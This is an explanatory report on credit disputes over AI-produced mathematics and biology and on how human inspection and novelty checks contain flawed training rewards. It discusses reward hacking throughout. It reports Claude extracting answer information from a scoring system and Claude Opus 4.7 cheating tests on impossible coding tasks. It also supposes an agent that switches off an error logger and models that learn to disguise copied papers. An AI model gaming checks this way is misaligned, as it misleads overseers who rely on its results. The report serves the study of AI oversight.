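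OpenAI's staff also influenced the search. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster disputes. By the company's own account, people moved agents to the most promising problem, supplied the Euler result and passed ideas between groups. But Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the staff could have chosen where to search without finding the argument themselves.

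The two sides also disagree about private conversations over credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. TNW could not verify either account, and neither account, even if true, would show where the proof came from.

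On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. Nobody outside the team could fully check it, because one of its key steps depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released. If the paper is correct, it goes beyond OpenAI's result, but its correctness would not settle whether the pair's earlier drafts had helped OpenAI.

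### The ART enzymes

The second dispute is in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, called ART, in a search by about 950 agents. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says the group had not published this work but had shared part of it with Claude. Anthropic denies that its result came from the group's work.

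Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof for the Euler equations, and they do not claim to have proved OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem first. Mestre's group, however, says it already had the finding that Claude reached. If so, the finding was new to the published record but not to the group, even if Claude reached it without the group's help.

The group could support its claim to have been first with dated notebooks, files or emails, which people could examine without access to Anthropic's systems. Neither these records nor laboratory tests could show whether Claude had learned anything from the group. The tests can establish what an enzyme does, but the results would be the same whoever had the idea.

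Repeat runs missed the pattern behind the discovery, which is hard to interpret because a search by hundreds of agents may find something rare by luck and then miss it the next time. If such a search succeeds one time in ten, three repeats will all fail 73% of the time. A model that had learned the answer clearly in training would presumably find it more often than that, so the misses count slightly in Anthropic's favour. They do not rule out that the model learned a little of the group's work in training and that this affected only some runs.

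### Training records, run logs and repeat runs

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Outsiders can't answer that by inspecting a proof more carefully, because the companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

Training records are the most direct evidence of whether the drafts reached the model through training. TNW points out that it matters which products and plans the pair used, and whether the terms let OpenAI train on their data. If the terms excluded the data and the company followed them, the drafts could not have reached the model this way. If the terms allowed training, someone would have to check whether OpenAI used the data and in which model. Searching the training text for sentences from the drafts would not be enough, because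 data derived from a conversation might be a summary or a record of which answers the user accepted, and either could teach a model which approaches work.

Users can't make these checks themselves. Notebookcheck reports a similar complaint from another mathematician, who had asked OpenAI about access to his unpublished work while its system was working on a proof. He received a one-line denial, which he now considers misleading because he thinks it dealt only with direct access. He had switched off the setting that allows training on his chats, but users can't audit that setting, and switching it off doesn't show whether earlier chats were used for training.

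Logs of the run could show which pages the agents read, what instructions staff gave them and when the idea behind the proof first appeared. A log full of failed attempts that gradually led to the proof would make copying less likely. If the main idea appeared suddenly and fully formed, that would be more suspicious but not conclusive, since a capable model might have produced it without copying. Logs can't show what the model had learned before the run, and models seldom name the source of an idea.

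OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. Independent experts could examine the full logs, but the logs contain 2.7 million messages, so the experts would need software to search them, and that software could miss a reworded idea.

Companies have begun to disclose more about their mathematical results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory panel urged them to name the model and publish the prompts and computing power used. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, it included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and the number of problems attempted. These details help people judge how impressive a result is and plan how to repeat it, but they do not show whether the training data included unpublished work.

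Somebody could also repeat the search with a model trained before the disputed drafts existed. The agents' stored copy of the internet would need the same cutoff date, and the prompts would have to exclude ideas from the later run. If the older model found the result, the drafts were not necessary. If it failed, the cause might be the missing drafts or the model's weaker capabilities. OpenAI describes its internal model as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so an older model's failure would be particularly hard to interpret.

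Comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the drafts and one without, would largely avoid this problem. Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, but a company could start both versions from a copy saved before the drafts entered the training data. It would then need to run each version many times, since either might succeed or fail by luck.

A cheaper test could address Buckmaster's narrower suspicion about the outside force. Researchers could give older models the official problem statement many times and record how often they chose the forced version and proposed something like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. If the models regularly did both, OpenAI's choice of route would not be evidence that its model had learned from the pair's drafts.

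## How does inspection change the risk of a flawed reward?

Inspection can stop a bad idea before anyone relies on it, though it may not show where the idea came from. A model trained on a poor measure of novelty may write hundreds of old or worthless proposals. If a competent person reads them before acting on them, the main harm is the time that person loses.

### Outputs that can wait

Nobody gets that chance when an agent's actions take effect at once. Suppose a company trains an agent to look after its servers and rewards it for reducing the number of error messages. The agent may learn to switch off the program that writes the messages. By the time an engineer looks, the company may have missed a serious fault, and correcting the reward will not undo the damage.

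No company could employ enough people to read every answer from a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day, but it can inspect a random sample. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost certainly include a fault that affects one answer in 100, but has only about a 10% chance of including one that affects one in 10,000. That rarer fault would still affect about 1,000 answers a day.

A research proposal has no effect until somebody acts on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If reward hacking spoils an attempt to make a model more capable, the developers lose some time and try again, but they may not get a second attempt if it spoils the argument that a powerful AI system is safe.

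However, AI research systems that run experiments are also agents, and their code takes effect before anyone reads the paper. Inspecting the final paper therefore protects its readers but does not limit what the system does while producing it. In the weak-to-strong study, Claude extracted information about the correct answers from the scoring system before the researchers caught it.

Relying on inspection to contain a flawed reward is reasonable under four conditions:

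- Inspection comes before use. Somebody competent examines the output before people build on it or another AI system takes it as a starting point.
- Inspection is independent of the reward. An inspector who uses the same search engine as the novelty check will tend to miss the same papers.
- Inspectors keep up with the volume. If they fall behind, they have to hurry or let outputs through unread.
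- Inspectors can see the errors that matter. A specialist may recognise a published source, but can't recognise an unpublished draft that they have never seen.

### The cost of inspecting 1,000 ideas

Suppose a system writes 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are new, and a specialist needs four hours to inspect each idea. Inspecting all 1,000 takes 4,000 hours, or 80 hours for each new idea.

A novelty check can reduce this greatly if it works as well as CLAIMNOV did on the main test in Liu and colleagues' audit, where it caught 97% of repeated ideas and wrongly flagged 1.5% of new ones. Such a check would pass 49 of the 50 new ideas and about 29 of the 950 old ones. If it caught only 18% of repeats, as CLAIMNOV did when they were undisguised, the reduction would be small.

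| Check used before inspection | Ideas left to inspect | New ideas among them | Hours per new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 80 |
| Catches 97% of old ideas | 78 | 49 | 6.3 |
| Catches 18% of old ideas | 828 | 49 | 67 |

The table assumes that specialists never make mistakes. If they wrongly accept one old idea in ten, then without a check they will accept 95 old ideas along with the 50 new ones. The better check reduces that number, but how far depends heavily on whether the specialists' mistakes are independent of the check's. If they are, the specialists will accept only about three old ideas. If the specialists overlook everything the check overlooks, they will accept all 29 old ideas that pass it, and more than a third of the ideas they approve will be old.

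### Training a model against the check

These catch rates may not hold once a developer uses the check as a reward. Each is an average over the kinds of old ideas a model produces, and training changes which kinds it produces.

Suppose the model earns a reward whenever an idea passes the better check, and training makes all passing ideas more common in the same proportion until the model writes only those. Of the next 1,000 ideas, about 633 will be new and 367 old. The check will pass all of them, so its catch rate will fall from 97% to zero. The training will still be a success, because inspection will take the same 6.3 hours per new idea and the developer will have many more new ideas to choose from.

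Training will probably favour reworded papers over new ideas. Rewording an old paper so that the check doesn't recognise it is probably easier than having a new idea, and a model can do it with almost any paper. If reworded papers come to make up 95% of the output, the check will pass them all and inspectors will again spend 80 hours for each new idea they find. The result could be worse if the model also repeats its new ideas, since 50 versions of one idea are worth no more than one.

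In both cases the developer sees a pass rate of 100%. A specialist who reads 20 random ideas and recognises most of them will know that something is wrong, so detecting a badly flawed reward takes much less work than inspecting every output. Sampling works less well for errors that are rare or hard to recognise.

### When inspectors' verdicts become the reward

Human inspectors usually judge ideas better than an automatic check does, so a developer may want to train on their verdicts. Those verdicts then become the proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to the inspectors' mistakes just as it does to a program's.

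For example, suppose a model writes 100 flawed proposals. Ninety have obvious faults, which inspectors catch 95% of the time, and ten have subtle faults, which they catch 20% of the time. The inspectors miss about 13 proposals, eight of which have subtle faults. If training then reduces each kind of proposal in proportion to how often inspectors reject it, the result depends on what the model writes instead.

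| Stage | Flawed proposals | With subtle faults | Missed by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 10 | 13 |
| After training, if sound proposals replace the rejected ones | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| After training, if more flawed proposals replace them | 100 | 64 | 53 |

In both outcomes the inspectors' catch rate falls from about 87% to 47%, although they are as careful as before. The lower rate does no harm if the model can do the task, because fewer flawed proposals then get through than before. If the model can't do the task, the training mostly teaches it to make mistakes that inspectors overlook.

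A weaker form of the same pressure exists whenever developers read a model's outputs, correct the reward and train again, because only the hacks they notice get removed. As a precaution, they could keep a second group of inspectors whose verdicts never influence training, and compare its acceptance rate with the first group's. This would expose weaknesses peculiar to the first group, but not errors that nearly every specialist in the field would miss.

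### Four reasons why reviewers may miss errors

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the fullest version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They discuss alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They imagine AI agents doing more and more of the research used to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

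They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. Training on human approval makes work look right to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

They give three other reasons why reviewers may find an AI system's errors harder to spot than a person's:

- AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of a test to the model that is taking it. Human researchers seldom do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.
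- Some arguments may be beyond human reviewers, for example because they depend on concepts that people don't have.
- Errors may be correlated, because agents share training data, training methods and often the same parameters.

Correlated errors matter when people combine several results. If ten papers each have an independent one in five chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a one in five chance of being false, they will all be wrong one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues add that a large volume of research makes such shared assumptions harder to find and pressures reviewers to work quickly.

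The argument about optimisation seems right in principle, but the paper doesn't measure how quickly errors become concentrated or how much worse reviewers then perform. It does cite signs of trouble in current models. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. The researchers accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

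Novelty only partly fits Bowkis and colleagues' description of a hard task. If somebody finds an earlier paper with the same method, other specialists can compare it with the proposal and will often agree. Deciding whether a small difference makes an idea new enough to pursue fits the description much better. Correlated errors are a clear danger in judging novelty, since a specialist who searches the literature using the model that wrote the proposal may miss the same earlier work the model missed.

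They also acknowledge that later work corrects mistakes in most fields. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. This works less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment is more dangerous because a company may release a harmful system before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment. If inspectors wrongly accept a research idea as new, people will usually have more chances to notice the mistake.

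### Evaluating the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because evaluators can consider the process that produced an output as well as the output itself. Someone checking whether a physics textbook is accurate can work through its claims, or look at who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Most real evaluations do some of both.

The two kinds of evidence also affect each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent it. The same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

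The same holds for a proposal that passes a novelty check. In the workload example, an idea that passes the better check has a 63% chance of being new if the model has never trained against that check, but the chance may be only 5% if the model has learned to write disguised copies. An inspector who knows how the developer trained the model can decide how hard to look for a source the idea was copied from.

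Developers can also get evidence about the process from tests on easier cases. Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems of one difficulty and testing it on slightly harder ones that people can still evaluate. Good results would give some reason to trust it on problems people can't evaluate. For novelty, developers could first test a model in subfields where specialists reliably recognise old ideas, then decide how far to trust it elsewhere. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might also help. A model that was deliberately misleading its developers could corrupt both kinds of evidence, so Carlsmith treats detecting such models as a separate and essential task.

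Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods, and thinks people are much worse at evaluating work that they can only think about. He hopes that AI systems can do much of the testable research first, including research on better ways to evaluate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on easier tasks will carry over to tasks where nobody can measure performance properly.

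An older proposal goes further and supervises the process during training. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Ought, a research organisation that developed an AI research assistant, distinguishes between systems that learn from final results and systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of the second kind. Engineers expected it to work before its launch because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, without having seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought argues that supervising the process suits long-term forecasting and theoretical research, where outcome data are scarce, and that it leaves no measure of final results for a system to game.

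To assess novelty with a process of this kind, a system might list a proposal's claims, search for each one under several names, read the closest papers and explain how the claim differs from them. An inspector could then notice if the system had searched only for a name it had invented. Inspecting these steps is more informative than a score, but it requires people who can judge them competently. If a language model scores the steps and those scores become a reward, as they did for AI Night-Scientist, each score is another proxy.

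Ought also expects developers to be tempted away from process supervision, because training a whole system on its final results almost always improves its score on any single measure of success. As the parts adapt to that measure, they may stop doing the jobs people designed them for. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on final results have largely replaced more structured ones.

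### Do failures show when people use the work?

A good reply to some of these worries is that bad work often becomes apparent in use. A program that passes its tests by cheating still doesn't do its job, and the people who run it will eventually find out. On this view, careful evaluation before use is needed mainly where failure would come late and do great damage, as with a bridge or a safety assessment. A developer could also withhold a reward until the consequences of the work were clear.

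Carlsmith worries about relying on such feedback because it can take a long time to arrive and may provide few training examples. It is unclear how serious this problem is, since people manage long projects without having practised hundreds of similar ones, and sufficiently capable AI systems might do the same.

People who use a method can usually tell whether it works, but they are unlikely to learn whether it is new, because a technique from 2015 works just as well when an AI system presents it as a discovery in 2026. Publicity is more likely to expose the mistake, as it did with Erdős problem 333, but few research ideas attract that much attention. An old method that works is still useful to the person who receives it, so this kind of error often does little harm beyond misplaced credit and time spent rediscovering the method.

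### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 shows how quickly AI systems can produce more research than people can read. The company published 722 manuscripts at once, grouped into 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro.

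The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. This is a small example of the correlated errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

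Specialists struggled even to decide what to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven of interest, only one of which had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician was overwhelmed just going through the list of abstracts, which ran to about 40 pages. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

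Experts also turn first to the most famous results. The October release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. By late November nobody had verified it, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he did not know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The same article reports that researchers took only about a week to verify an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

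### How far formal proofs help

Formal proofs can greatly reduce the work of inspection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the release have a version in Lean. For these, a mathematician can check the Lean statement instead of every step of the proof.

As a rough illustration, suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to examine a main result fully, but only four hours to check a Lean statement and search for earlier work. Examining all 372 main results without Lean would take 7,440 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. With Lean proofs for 42% of them, it would take about 4,900 hours. If every main result had a Lean proof, it would take about 1,500 hours. These figures leave out the time needed to understand the proofs well enough to use their ideas, and Lean does little to reduce that time.

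The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

OpenAI had been more cautious with a smaller set of results in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says it helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. Experts still found that one of these results was less novel than it first appeared, which a Lean proof could not have revealed. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reports.

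OpenAI instead withheld the written proof of its Yang–Mills result while a committee of five physicists examined it. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians have criticised such secrecy for increasing the risk of needless errors. A small committee may lack a specialist who would recognise a mistake or an old argument. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have let outsiders begin with the results most likely to be correct and given OpenAI more time to check the rest.
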